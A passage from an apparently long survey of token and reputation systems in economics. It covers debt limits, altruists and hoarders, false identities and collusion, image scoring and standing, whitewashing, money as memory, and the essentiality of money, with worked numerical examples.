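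Sentenac and colleagues (2026) also propose a system for populations that agents enter and leave. It limits how many tokens an agent can hold and settles accounts in real money when an agent reaches a limit or leaves. Settling on exit removes the incentive to run up a debt and leave. This option isn't available to systems that adopted tokens because they could not or would not use money, such as kidney exchange.

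Debt limits appeared earlier in models of two partners who meet repeatedly. Möbius (2001), and later Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), studied partners who only sometimes have the chance to do a favour and cannot see whether the other had the chance. Refusing all future favours after one missed favour would be a poor rule, since an honest partner may have had no chance to help. In Möbius's scheme, each partner does favours until the other owes a certain number, then waits for some in return.

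The limit prevents some favours even if both partners are honest. Suppose neither may owe more than one favour, which is the same as having two tokens between them, and a coin decides who needs help each round. The balance is then equally often at −1, 0 and 1, and a third of favours don't happen. With a limit of two, a fifth don't happen. Hauser and Hopenhayn found that the partners can do better than a fixed limit if the amount a favour adds to the debt varies with the balance and old debts are gradually forgiven. Forgiveness works here because there is only one debtor and one creditor, and both know the balance. In a population of strangers, forgiving debts would mean handing out tokens, with the same risk of a crash.

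## Altruists, hoarders and false identities

So far, the agents in the token models dislike working, want tokens only for the favours they buy, and act alone under a single name. A real system will also have some users who enjoy helping and others who collect tokens for their own sake. Some will open several accounts or share their tokens with friends.

### Pleasure in helping

In the mildest kind of altruism, a provider gets pleasure worth w from doing a favour. This lowers the cost of the favour from c to c − w and changes nothing else, so all the earlier conditions apply with b/(c − w) in place of b/c.

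In the one-token economy with δ = 0.9, where half the agents hold a token, providers work only if b/c is at least 1.44, so they don't provide a favour worth 1.3 times its cost. If they get pleasure w = 0.2c from providing it, their net cost falls to 0.8c, the ratio rises to 1.3/0.8, or about 1.63, and they work. Pleasure of 0.1c would be just enough.

An agent with w = 0.2c still wouldn't help for free, because that requires w to be at least c. If its pleasure comes from the client's benefit, it values that benefit only 15% as much as its own, and would need to value it 77% as much to help for free. A weak taste for helping matters when a token is almost worth earning.

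It also lets more tokens circulate. In the volunteer model with δ = 0.9 and b/c = 2, the critical supply would rise from 2.12 to about 2.47 tokens per agent if every agent had w = 0.2c.

### Agents who serve everybody

When w exceeds c, an agent volunteers every time, whether or not the client can pay. Friedman and colleagues call any agent that behaves this way an altruist, whatever the reason. Some people enjoy providing the music that others play, and a naive user with a good connection may share files without thinking about it.

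File-sharing networks seem to contain such agents. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled 24 hours of traffic and found that the top 1% of hosts sharing files returned nearly half of all responses. Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005), in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, updated the analysis and concluded that the network's performance was getting worse.

With enough altruists, nobody else has a reason to work. An agent with no tokens misses a favour only when no altruist can provide it, so those rare occasions are all that a token is good for. Friedman and colleagues compare the most an agent could ever gain from tokens with the cost of earning one:

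1. Suppose there are A altruists, each able to meet any given request with probability 1%. The chance that none of them can is 0.99^A.
2. An ordinary agent makes one request a day, worth b = 1. Even if tokens always got it the favours that altruists could not provide, they would add no more than 0.99^A a day on average.
3. With δ = 0.9999 per day, that gain is worth at most 0.99^A/(1 − 0.9999), or 10,000 × 0.99^A, over the whole future.
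4. Doing one favour costs c = 0.1. If 10,000 × 0.99^A is below 0.1, a single favour costs more than all the tokens the agent could ever earn are worth.

The last condition requires 0.99^A < 0.00001, so A must exceed ln(0.00001)/ln(0.99), or just over 1,145. Never volunteering is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. Friedman and colleagues conclude that adding a reputation system to a network with that many altruists would have no effect on rational users.

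The number of altruists is this large because the agents are so patient. A δ of 0.9999 per day is about 0.96 per year, so they would work today for a token they might not need for decades. If δ were 0.99 per day, 688 altruists would be enough. The proof slightly overestimates the value of a token. Calculating the value of a first token directly shows that working stops being worthwhile at about 1,135 altruists, when an agent would wait nearly 250 years on average to use the token.

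The number of altruists needed does not depend on how many other agents there are, which seems the least realistic part of the argument. In a network of a million users who each make one request a day, 1,145 altruists would each have to do nearly 900 favours a day. The model allows this because an altruist's chance of being able to help stays at 1% no matter how many favours it has just done.

The Gnutella figures also cannot confirm that altruists crowd out other providers. Gnutella had no tokens or other payment, so ordinary users would have had no reason to share files even if there had been no altruists. Kash, Friedman and Halpern nevertheless describe Gnutella in *Optimizing Scrip Systems* as essentially a system that its altruists have crashed.

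BitTorrent is a closer parallel because users who upload to others get noticeably faster downloads. According to *Building Better Incentives for Robustness in BitTorrent* (2011), a client that can recognise altruistic peers may get enough from them that it doesn't need peers who expect something in return. BitTyrant, a modified BitTorrent client, exploits this free service while giving away less of its own.

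### A little free service, and too much

A smaller number of altruists does some good. In *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern suppose that altruists meet a fraction a of all requests and that clients must pay a token for the rest. The ordinary agents' total gain per request is then

ab + (1 − a)(1 − z)(b − c),

where z is the share of ordinary agents with no tokens. A free favour is worth b to them as a group, and a paid one only b − c, because one of them has to do the work. They prove that this total rises with a for as long as ordinary agents keep working.

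But altruists also do work that would have earned another agent a token, and clients who get free favours keep their tokens. An agent's holdings rise and fall as before, but slower by a factor of 1/(1 − a). The agent therefore waits longer to use each token, as it would if too many tokens were in circulation. Both the threshold at which it stops working and the critical token supply fall.

The table applies this to the volunteer model with δ = 0.9, b = 2 and c = 1. The last two columns show ordinary agents' gain per request for two supplies.

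| Requests that altruists meet | Critical supply (tokens per agent) | Gain with 2 tokens per agent | Gain with 1.75 tokens per agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.12 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 1.99 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 1.82 | 0.40 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.77 | 0.60 | 1.27 |

With two tokens per agent, ordinary agents stop working once altruists meet about 10% of requests, leaving only the free service. Altruists would then have to meet 44% of requests for ordinary agents to be as well off as they were without altruists. With 1.75 tokens per agent, ordinary agents keep working even when altruists meet 30% of requests. A designer who notices altruists should therefore take tokens out of circulation.

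The proof assumes that all ordinary agents are alike, numerous and patient, and that they use the equilibrium with the highest threshold. It also leaves out the altruists' own welfare. Friedman and colleagues remarked that a system full of altruists is in some sense not a problem, because the altruists are presumably happy and everyone else gets nearly all their requests met for free. They worried that such a system would not last, since internet providers and some universities had begun to restrict or charge heavy users.

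### Do real altruists serve everyone?

Altruists crowd out other providers only if they also serve agents who never help anybody. If agents lost the altruists' help by refusing others, they would have a reason to serve.

Few people help unconditionally in prisoner's dilemma experiments. In *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, subjects also stated what they expected their partner to do. Even the more altruistic ones cooperated while expecting the partner to defect in only 2.8% of their decisions in a single game and less than 6% in repeated games. But cooperating with a defector meant giving up €10 and getting nothing. When the same subjects could divide €10 as they liked, they gave away about €4 on average.

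People seem more generous in public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a common pot. *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* classified 54% of a small control group as conditional cooperators, who give if others do, and 21% as free riders. But *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes a study by Kurzban and Houser in which 25% of players gave most of their money whatever the others did. Weber and Murnighan found that such players led others to give more, rather than crowding out their gifts. This may be because a large gift to a common pot still leaves room for other gifts, whereas a favour from an altruist leaves nothing for anyone else to do.

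How much altruists give may also depend on how many others contribute. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) model users who each have a level of generosity and contribute as long as their share of the total burden does not exceed it.

Suppose that users' generosity is spread evenly between 0 and 5 times the cost of meeting one user's requests. If 72% of users contribute, each bears 1.38 times that cost, and 72% are generous enough to bear it. If the share of contributors fell below 28%, each would bear more than 3.6 times the cost, contributors would leave faster than others joined, and sharing would end. If the maximum generosity were below 4 times the cost, sharing could not last at any level. Feldman and colleagues also find that a system whose users are not generous enough on average needs intervention to survive.

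*Club Formation by Rational Sharing* notes that the model does not explain where generosity comes from. The model is still probably a better guide than one that assumes a fixed group of altruists who never stop serving, at least for services that take significant effort or bandwidth. If the model is right, altruists who had to serve a growing number of agents alone would tend to give up.

### Hoarders

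A hoarder is an agent that values tokens for their own sake and keeps volunteering no matter how many it has. An altruist that insisted on payment would behave exactly the same way. Free service has the same effect as adding tokens, and hoarding has the same effect as removing them. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* gives an example of the urge to accumulate from SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to process data. Some contributors returned fake results to climb its rankings.

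Suppose that in the volunteer example with two tokens per agent, 10% of agents are hoarders, who spend a token whenever they want a favour but never stop earning. They end up with 26% of the tokens. Ordinary agents now find work harder to get and raise their threshold from three tokens to four, but 28% of them have no tokens at any one time, compared with 12% before. Hoarders that never spent would do more harm, because over time they would collect every token in a fixed supply.

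Hoarders prevent crashes. With 2.2 tokens per agent, all ordinary agents would normally stop working. If 10% of agents are hoarders, somebody is always willing to accept a token, so tokens keep their value. Ordinary agents then work until they hold three tokens, and 71% of their requests succeed.

Kash, Friedman and Halpern therefore find that the best response to hoarders is to issue more tokens, in theory without limit. The benefit is small in this example, where even an unlimited supply would raise the share of successful requests only to 75%. They also doubt that people would keep hoarding something so easy to get. Sentenac and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that agents with large balances may have little reason to keep serving. This concern applies to ordinary agents but not to hoarders.

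### False identities

An agent can also run several accounts, which computer scientists call sybils. This helps if each new account comes with free tokens, but Kash, Friedman and Halpern show in *Manipulating Scrip Systems* that false identities help even if new accounts start empty. When a system picks a volunteer at random, an agent with two accounts is twice as likely to get the job.

Let R be an agent's chance of earning a token in a round when it volunteers, divided by its chance of spending one. If the agent stops working at k tokens, the share of its requests that it can pay for is

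(R − R^(k+1)) / (1 − R^(k+1)),

or k/(k+1) when R = 1. Each extra account adds the original value of R again.

The table shows this in the volunteer example when only one agent opens extra accounts. With half a token per agent, R starts at 0.34 and k is 5. With two tokens per agent, R starts at 1.52 and k is 3.

| Accounts | Requests it can pay for, half a token per agent | Requests it can pay for, two tokens per agent |
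| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.6% | 88.0% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 93.1% | 99.6% |

The returns from extra accounts fall quickly, and they are small from the start when tokens are plentiful. Each extra request that the agent can pay for brings it b − c = 1, so in the time it takes to make one request, a second account is worth about 0.3 if tokens are scarce and 0.1 if they are plentiful. If running the account cost 0.2 over the same time, an agent would open one only when tokens were scarce. Designers can impose such costs by, for example, tying accounts to credit cards or requiring users to solve a cryptographic puzzle for each new account.

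*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) extends this approach to games in general. It adds a cost that depends on the number of identities and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a mechanism to be proof against false identities. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) examines what costs would deter false identities in markets where people trade bundles of goods.

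It is best to impose the cost early, before many agents have false identities. As more agents open extra accounts, honest agents get less work, run out of tokens more often and have more to gain from a second account. If every agent ends up with two accounts, each has the same chance of work as at the start but must maintain an extra account.

When only a few agents have false identities, the others can benefit. Agents with many accounts earn tokens so easily that they soon reach their threshold and stop competing for work, and they can nearly always pay for what they want. In one example, Kash and colleagues let 20% of 10,000 agents open extra accounts. Total welfare rose once each of these agents had at least two extra accounts, but the honest agents gained only when each of these agents had at least eight.

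Allowing false identities is a poor way to improve a system, because it also causes a monetary crash at a lower token supply. In the same example, the market crashed at just over 10.25 tokens per agent when nobody had false identities. When a fifth of the agents had one each, it crashed at 9.5, a supply that had been close to the best possible. A designer who mistook the new accounts for new users and issued tokens for them would make a crash even more likely. Kash and colleagues prove that if agents are otherwise alike, a designer can do at least as well by changing the token supply as by allowing false identities.

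The argument doesn't depend on why an agent gets more work. If clients prefer providers who advertise fast connections, for instance, providers have a reason to exaggerate their speed.

### Pooling tokens

Agents who collude can share their tokens, so any member can ask for a favour as long as one of them has a token left. In the volunteer example with two tokens per agent, an agent on its own is out of tokens 12% of the time. If two agents pool their tokens and both work until they hold six between them, they run out only 3% of the time. If they stop working at five, they still run out less than 5% of the time.

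Outsiders usually gain too, because colluders need to work less often and so leave more work for everyone else. Kash and colleagues find that the effect on outsiders depends on group size. Small groups still pay outsiders for nearly every favour, so everybody benefits. In larger groups, members do more favours for each other without using tokens, so outsiders have fewer chances to earn, though they still tend to do better than without collusion. Very large groups need so few tokens that they hardly compete for work, and outsiders gain again.

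These results assume that prices are fixed, that all members of a group are alike, and that an agent volunteers only for work it can do itself. If members can pass jobs to each other, as they could with computing tasks, they act as one another's false identities. Collusion can also cause a crash when the token supply is close to the critical level, because when tokens are easier to earn, everyone is less willing to work for another one.

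Kash and colleagues expect colluding groups to stay small because members have to persuade one another to contribute, which is hard and is the problem the token system exists to solve.

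## Records and reputations compared with tokens

A provider who is paid with a token does not need to know anything about the client. If providers can look up what a client has done, the token seems unnecessary.

### A record that everyone can see

Suppose a website lists every agent's conduct. Everyone helps clients in good standing, and an agent that refuses such a client loses its standing forever. An agent in good standing is a client with probability ρ per round, and every provider it meets will serve it. It is a provider with the same probability, so it expects ρ(b − c) per round. The return rate is therefore ρ, and helping pays if

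b/c ≥ 1 + (1−δ)/(δρ).

With δ = 0.9 and ρ = 1/2, the required ratio is 1.22, the same as for two partners who always meet, and it does not depend on population size.

With one token for every two agents, it was 1.44. The gap comes entirely from providers who already hold a token and turn clients away. They make up half the population, so they cut the return rate from 1/2 to 1/4. Agents in good standing keep serving because they always want to maintain that standing.

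At the critical ratio, a refusal is equally damaging to a token earner and to an agent with a public record. The token earner loses one favour and the other agent loses all its future favours, but that agent would have to go on doing favours to keep its standing, and at that ratio each of them is worth exactly its cost. When favours are worth more, the agent with a public record loses more. With b = 2 and c = 1, a refusal saves 1 under either system, but it forfeits a future worth 4.5 under the public record and a token worth 1.23 in the token economy. The public record therefore leaves far more room for agents who misjudge the benefit or are less patient than the designer thought.

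Records also waste fewer meetings than tokens do. With records, every meeting ends in a favour, compared with one in four when agents hold at most one token. Letting agents hold more tokens narrows this gap, but even when they can hold up to five, 31% of meetings end without a favour.

### Telling a punishment from a refusal

All this assumes that someone can tell which agents deserve to lose their standing. An agent that turns away a known refuser supports the system, but it has also declined to help.

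In Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which a fixed rule updates after each meeting. Kandori proved that with such labels a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Jindani's *Community enforcement using modal actions* (2019) explains that the label is the number of rounds for which others should punish the agent. An agent gets a positive number for breaking the rules or for failing to punish somebody it should have punished.

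In the helping game with δ = 0.9, b = 2 and c = 1, a label that lasts three rounds is enough to deter refusal. Suppose that a labelled agent receives no help and does not have to give any until its label expires. It then loses (b − c)/2 = 0.5 on average in each round, or 0.45, 0.41 and 0.36 after discounting. The total is 1.22, more than the 1 it saved by refusing, whereas the total for two rounds would be only 0.86. An agent that meets a labelled client does better to refuse, since helping would lower its payoff by 1 and get it labelled too.

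Temporary labels also limit the harm from mistakes. If providers accidentally refuse 1% of the time, about 1.5% of agents are being punished at any moment. If exclusion were permanent, such mistakes would eventually exclude nearly everyone in a population of long-lived agents.

The weakness of this system is that the body assigning the labels has to see every meeting. Kandori thought that how this information would travel was perhaps the most important question his paper left open. Without a central body, agents have to work out the labels themselves. If A refused to serve B, judging A requires knowing whether B deserved it, which depends on whether B had wrongly refused C, and so on. Jindani points out that the history needed for these judgements grows without limit as the game goes on.

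### Image scoring

A simpler approach is to track how often an agent helps or refuses, regardless of whom it meets. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, gave each agent a score that starts at zero, rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses. A provider helps if the client's score is at least some cut-off, which differs between strategies. Each generation of 100 agents played 125 meetings, an average of 2.5 per agent, and agents then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. With b ten times c, the whole population had a cut-off of zero after 166 generations. Agents with this cut-off help newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

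For a mathematical version, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to the agent's last act as provider, good or bad. A provider knows its client's score with probability p and otherwise assumes that it is good. Agents who help only clients with good scores can then hold their own against agents who never help if

p > c/b

and the game lasts long enough. The expected number of rounds, 1/(1−δ), must exceed (pb + c)/(pb − c). Put in terms of b/c, the two requirements amount to

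b/c > (1/p) × [1 + (1−δ)/(δρ)], with ρ = 1/2.

If a provider can read a client's score only with probability p, the required ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, is the ratio for a public record divided by p. Providers who don't know that a client has refused to help others still help it, so a good score raises a client's expected benefit by only pb, compared with b under a public record. At δ = 0.9, the required ratio is 1.22 if everyone knows every score, 2.44 if providers know half of them, and 12.2 if they know a tenth. As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes p > c/b.

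Since p is a share of the population, large groups are at a disadvantage unless news reaches more agents in them. In one set of simulations, an average of ten randomly chosen agents saw each meeting. Over the long run, strategies that help agents with a neutral score made up 90% of the population in groups of 20 agents, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. A website that shows scores to everyone would remove this disadvantage.

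### Why the scores fail to hold

Image scoring has a deeper problem, which Nowak and Sigmund noticed themselves: an agent who punishes a refuser lowers its own score.

In the version where the score reflects only the last act, suppose δ = 0.9, b = 2, c = 1 and every provider is informed. An agent that refuses a client with a bad score saves 1 but has a bad score itself until it is next a provider. A good score over that period is worth 1.64 after discounting, so the agent does better to help. Everyone else reasons the same way, so clients with bad scores get help anyway and nobody has a reason to avoid a bad score.

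Changing the payoffs does not help either. An agent would rather help everyone at any ratio above 1.22 and no one at any ratio below it. It is indifferent only at exactly 1.22, so that is the only ratio at which it might be willing to treat good and bad clients differently. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) makes the general point that a partner's image has no effect on one's own future, so agents will discriminate only if they are indifferent between helping and refusing.

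Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, which allowed random mutations, cycled endlessly. Discriminating agents drove out those who never helped. Agents who helped everyone then spread by chance, because they were at no disadvantage in a population of helpers. Once they were common, agents who never helped could invade again. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without agents who helped everyone. The condition p > c/b is therefore necessary, but it protects discriminators only against agents who never help and gives them no advantage over those who help everyone.

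Standing, an older idea that Sugden described in 1986, fixes the incentive problem. An agent loses its good standing if it refuses a client in good standing but not if it refuses one in bad standing. An agent that turns away a client in bad standing therefore saves c and keeps its own good standing, so it strictly prefers to do so. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa systematically examined the possible rules of this kind and found eight, the "leading eight", under which cooperation survives errors. Such rules can also work when agents see only some of the acts. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* reports a search for stable rules in that setting, and its results agree with Nowak and Sigmund's condition.

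But standing brings back Jindani's regress, since judging a refusal again requires knowing the client's standing, which depends on the standing of its own past clients. A central record-keeper needs only one bit per agent, good or bad, if it updates the bit after every meeting. Villagers who rely on gossip would have to agree about a long chain of events.

### Records of an agent's own acts

Clark and colleagues asked how much cooperation a large population can sustain if each agent's record lists only that agent's own actions. Agents have finite lives, so the probability of surviving another round serves as δ, and some acts of help are mistakenly recorded as refusals. In each match, both partners choose whether to help. Payoffs are scaled so that each partner gets 1 if both help and 0 if both refuse. An agent that refuses a helper gets 1 + g, and one that helps a refuser loses l.

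In the donation game, g and l both equal c/(b − c), because helping costs the same whatever the partner does. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) proves that whenever g is at least as large as l, the only strict equilibrium, where everyone would lose by deviating, is universal refusal, however patient the agents are. The reason, which also defeats image scoring, is that a refusal damages an agent's record equally whoever the partner was, so an agent willing to help a helper is also willing to help a refuser. Wolitzky notes that there are cooperative equilibria in which agents are indifferent, but that Heller and Mohlin found them fragile.

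If an agent loses more by helping a partner who refuses than by helping one who helps, it can have a strict reason to discriminate. Clark and colleagues give the example of mobbing a predator, which is much less dangerous when others join in. They study a rule under which a record stays good until it shows a set number of refusals and is then bad for life. Agents help only when both records are good. If the number is too low, mistakes alone ruin almost everyone's record over a long life, but if it is too high, an agent with a clean record can refuse many times before its record turns bad.

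The share of agents who can have good records is also limited. An agent one refusal away from a bad record must refuse the next bad partner it meets, and its own record then turns bad. Its good record is therefore worth the number of good partners it can expect to meet first, which is s/(1−s) if a share s of agents have good records. The agent will refuse only if this is less than l, the cost of helping a refuser, so s must be below l/(1+l), or about 71% when l = 2.5. Clark and colleagues prove that when lives are long and mistakes rare, the tolerant rule can reach this limit if g is below l/(1+l), and that no rule with permanently bad records can do better. If g is above l/(1+l), such rules support no cooperation.

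Their 2021 paper finds that cleverer rules can achieve full cooperation in some of these games if l exceeds g by enough, or if l exceeds g and g is small. When g is large, the rules work only if some agents help everyone, even known refusers, for part of their lives, because otherwise too many agents would end up with bad records.

### Adding a little context

Clark and colleagues also show that adding only the partner's action in each meeting to the record would be enough to sustain cooperation. Refusing someone who helped can then count as an offence, while refusing someone who also refused does not. With long lives and few mistakes, this supports full cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game. Agents in bad standing can regain good standing after a set number of meetings in which both partners refuse.

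In the one-sided helping game, the client has no move, so the meeting itself does not show whether the client deserved to be refused. The record must therefore also include the client's standing at the time, as Kandori's labels do.

In the two-sided game, agents can also punish by walking away, if the rules allow it and leaving gives both agents a payoff between those of mutual refusal and mutual help. An agent that expects its partner to help gains nothing by leaving, so leaving never needs to count as an offence, and a record of the agent's own acts is enough. This doesn't work for a provider in the helping game, where walking away is the same as refusing and also saves c.

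Jindani has a different remedy, which relies on each agent having several partners per round. If an agent refuses to help someone whom all the other partners helped, the agent has probably broken the rules. If the other partners refused too, the agent was probably punishing that person. So agents only need to know whether a partner has recently acted differently from the majority. In Jindani's prisoner's dilemma example, looking back one round is enough. The equilibrium survives occasional mistakes and a few agents who act at random. It fails if the only errors are errors of observation, because then everyone assumes they misread any unusual act and nobody punishes it.

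Less detailed records can make lending possible. Wolitzky's survey describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see exactly what a borrower did in each of the last T rounds. A borrower who defaulted exactly T rounds ago is about to have a clean record, so they have the same reason to repay as a borrower whose record is already clean, and lenders will lend to them. A default is then punished for only T − 1 rounds, but by the same reasoning lenders will forgive one that is T − 1 rounds old, and so on until no default is punished. If lenders learn only whether a borrower defaulted at any time in the last T rounds, they can't identify the borrowers whose punishment is nearly over, and lending is possible.

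All these systems depend on honest entries. When a trade on eBay goes wrong, the record contains only what the two parties choose to report. Wolitzky cites a study of transactions in 2006 and 2007 in which sellers often rated buyers just after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative, which looks like retaliation. In 2008 eBay replaced two-sided ratings with a system that rates only sellers. Tokens make such reports unnecessary, because the client has to hand one over.

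### Returning under a new name

An agent with a bad record can also abandon it and start again, which computer scientists call whitewashing. The file-sharing network Kazaa rated users by comparing how much they uploaded with how much they downloaded, and gave new users an average rating so as not to penalise them. According to Kash and colleagues, users found they could download until their rating fell, then delete their stored information and rejoin as new.

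*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much a community loses when its members can change their names for free. In its two-sided game, b = 2 and c = 1, and each round a share 1−δ of the agents leave and the same number of newcomers replace them. The complete history under each name is public. If names were fixed, everyone could refuse to help partners who had broken the rules in the previous round, and cooperation would be almost complete. When name changes are free, a rule-breaker can return in the next round under a new name and get help as a newcomer.

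Everyone could threaten to stop helping altogether after any refusal, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake nearly every round. What works is to make newcomers pay dues. Newcomers help veterans, and veterans refuse newcomers with some probability x. The right x follows from a veteran's temptation:

1. By refusing a veteran it should help, it saves c = 1 now and must return as a newcomer.
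2. As a newcomer, it would meet a veteran with probability δ, and that veteran would refuse it with probability x. Being refused costs it b = 2.
3. As a veteran, it would have met a newcomer with probability 1−δ and saved c = 1 by refusing it with probability x.
4. The change of name therefore costs 2δx + (1−δ)x = (1+δ)x, one round later. It deters the veteran if δ(1+δ)x is at least 1.

At δ = 0.9, veterans have to refuse newcomers 58% of the time. Average payoffs are then 2δ/(1+δ), or 95%, of what full cooperation would give. Over a lifetime, each agent loses about half the value of one round of mutual help. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen. The loss arises because agents can't tell true newcomers from old refusers posing as newcomers.

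A 5% loss is small next to the three-quarters of favours that fail in the one-token economy, but that figure depends on everyone seeing a complete and accurate history. Name changes do more harm when agents have less information. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, find that if records list only an agent's own acts and agents can erase them, agents do not cooperate in any strict equilibrium.

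An entry fee can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich users will keep out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that an agent can obtain only once. A trusted intermediary certifies one name per person for each community, using a cryptographic method that lets it sign the name without seeing it. An agent without such a name may take part, but others refuse to deal with it, so in equilibrium everyone uses one.

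A token system needs no such names, as long as newcomers start with no tokens.

### Money as a form of memory

Records did better than tokens in the comparison that opened this section. Kocherlakota's *Money is Memory* (1996) proves more generally that agents can achieve with memory any allocation of goods they can achieve with money. Memory here means that each agent knows the full history of everyone it has dealt with, directly or through others. Only in some economies can agents achieve with money everything they can achieve with memory.

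Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, gives the argument without the mathematics. John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants apples but has no bananas, so he pays John with money, which John uses to buy bananas from George. One can also describe these events as gifts, where John gives Paul apples and George later gives John bananas because of John's gift to Paul. The money only lets George know about John's gift, so George wouldn't need the money if he could look up the gift.

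A public history of all favours can replace the tokens in any token economy, turning it into a gift economy. From this history, everyone can calculate an imaginary balance for each agent, which rises when the agent helps and falls when it receives help. In the one-token economy, a provider with a balance of zero helps a client with a balance of one, and their balances swap. A client with a balance of zero gets nothing, because helping it would not raise the provider's balance. Agents face the same choices as before, so any equilibrium with tokens is also an equilibrium with balances, and nobody needs new power to enforce promises.

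However, a token balance omits most of an agent's history. An agent that has done twenty favours and received twenty has the same balance as one that has done and received none. Kocherlakota finds that money is a perfect substitute for memory in two of the three standard models of money, but a severely limited one in the third, the random-meetings model. This loss of history is why the one-token economy serves a quarter of requests when a public record could serve them all.

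Memory can do whatever money can, except that a full history may reveal too much when agents have lasting private characteristics. Kocherlakota imagines somebody with an inherited risk of heart disease. An insurer who could see every medical purchase might infer the risk and refuse cover, even though everyone would have wanted such cover to be available before learning their own risks. The amount of money a person holds reveals much less.

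### When tokens are still needed

Economists call money essential if it allows outcomes that agents could not reach without it. If a good public record makes money inessential, how bad does the record have to be before tokens are worth having?

In a fixed, finite population, contagion can support help without a record. Carmona (2000), in *Social Norms and Monetary Trading*, shows that the contagious equilibrium is better for everyone than the monetary one. But the contagious equilibrium is less stable and, unlike the monetary one, requires agents to be more patient as the population grows, which makes tokens more useful in large populations.

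Araujo and Camargo found that even poor records can make money unnecessary. In *Limited memory and the essentiality of money*, they suppose that only a fraction of a large but finite population has a public history. Some social norm still achieves the best possible outcome, however small the fraction and however large the population. *Money versus memory* reaches a similar conclusion for records that cover an agent's own acts and opportunities but not those of its past partners, even if the records cover only the very recent past.

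In the helping game, though, such records face the same objection as image scoring. They don't show whether a refused client deserved to be refused, so in a large population an agent may have no strict reason to help some clients and refuse others. An outcome that these records support in principle may therefore not survive small changes in what agents want. The one-token equilibrium doesn't have this weakness, because providers strictly prefer to serve token holders and refuse everyone else.

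*Money versus memory* also finds that tokens beat records outright when the record shows the favours an agent did but not the chances it had to do them. An agent with no recent favours may have refused to help, or it may not have met anyone who needed help. In the helping game with ρ = 1/2, a quarter of agents are not providers in either of two successive rounds, so a rule that shuts out anyone without a favour in the last two rounds would punish many who had refused no one. Lengthening the period protects them but gives real refusers more time before they are shut out. A token avoids this problem because it proves that a favour took place, and lacking one is not treated as an offence. Araujo and Camargo conclude that money is a record of past trading opportunities as well as of past acts, which they say monetary economists had overlooked.

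Records may also be good in one place and missing in another. Jin and Temzelides (1998), in *On the Local Interaction of Money and Credit*, place villages around a circle, where people are more likely to meet others from nearby. Each village knows its own members' histories but not those of outsiders. If someone refuses a visitor, the visitor's village permanently stops dealing with the refuser's village.

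In the version where all n villages are equally likely to meet, the return rate is ρ/n. With δ = 0.9, b/c = 2 and ρ = 1/2, help without payment is then possible only with four or fewer villages. When nearby villages meet more often, people help their neighbours without payment and ask strangers from far away for money. Better transport leads to more meetings with strangers and so more use of money, and better record-keeping leads to more credit. Jin and Temzelides had medieval England and Wales in mind, where small loans among acquaintances were common.

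Agents also have to agree on which system to use. In *A coordination approach to the essentiality of money*, Araujo and Guimarães compare money with a form of credit that is strictly more efficient when everyone uses it. Patient agents still settle on money under a wider range of conditions than they settle on credit. Money can therefore be essential because people can count on one another to use it.

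### One state per agent

Dollberg and Zohar treat tokens and records as the same kind of thing. Each agent has a state that its partners can see, and when one agent does another a favour, both states change according to a published rule, which may involve chance. Tokens are the special case in which the state is a number and the provider gains whatever the client loses.

Dollberg and Zohar suspect that no rule beats passing one token when agents have two states. With three states, agents can hold up to two tokens. They then serve at most 44.4% of requests under ordinary payments, and Dollberg and Zohar prove that another rule does better. Under that rule, a client with two tokens always pays one, but a client with one token sometimes gets to keep it, so richer clients pay more on average.

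In their example, b = 5, c = 3 and δ = 0.99. As the poorer client's chance of keeping its token rises from zero to 15%, the share of requests served rises from 44.4% to 45.7%. This discount leaves fewer agents with no tokens and fewer with as many as they can hold. It can't exceed 15%, because it makes providers less likely to earn a token. At 15%, an agent with one token that serves a client with one token has an 85% chance of earning a second. That chance is worth 3.0, exactly the cost of the work, so the agent would refuse if the discount were any larger.

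The gain is small, and with a plain good-or-bad record, agents in the same population would serve every request using only two states. Dollberg and Zohar's rules can't reproduce such a record because states change only when a favour takes place, so nobody can later hold a refusal against the provider. Dollberg and Zohar conjecture that for any such rule with infinitely many states, some rule with finitely many does at least as well.

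## Experiments with people

Punishment that spreads, tokens and records can each sustain help among agents who work out their best move. To test whether people also keep helping, economists have paid volunteers to play the helping game over computer networks, with a random draw after each round deciding whether the game continues. Most of this evidence comes from experiments by Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni, which share one basic design.

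### Help in groups of two to 32

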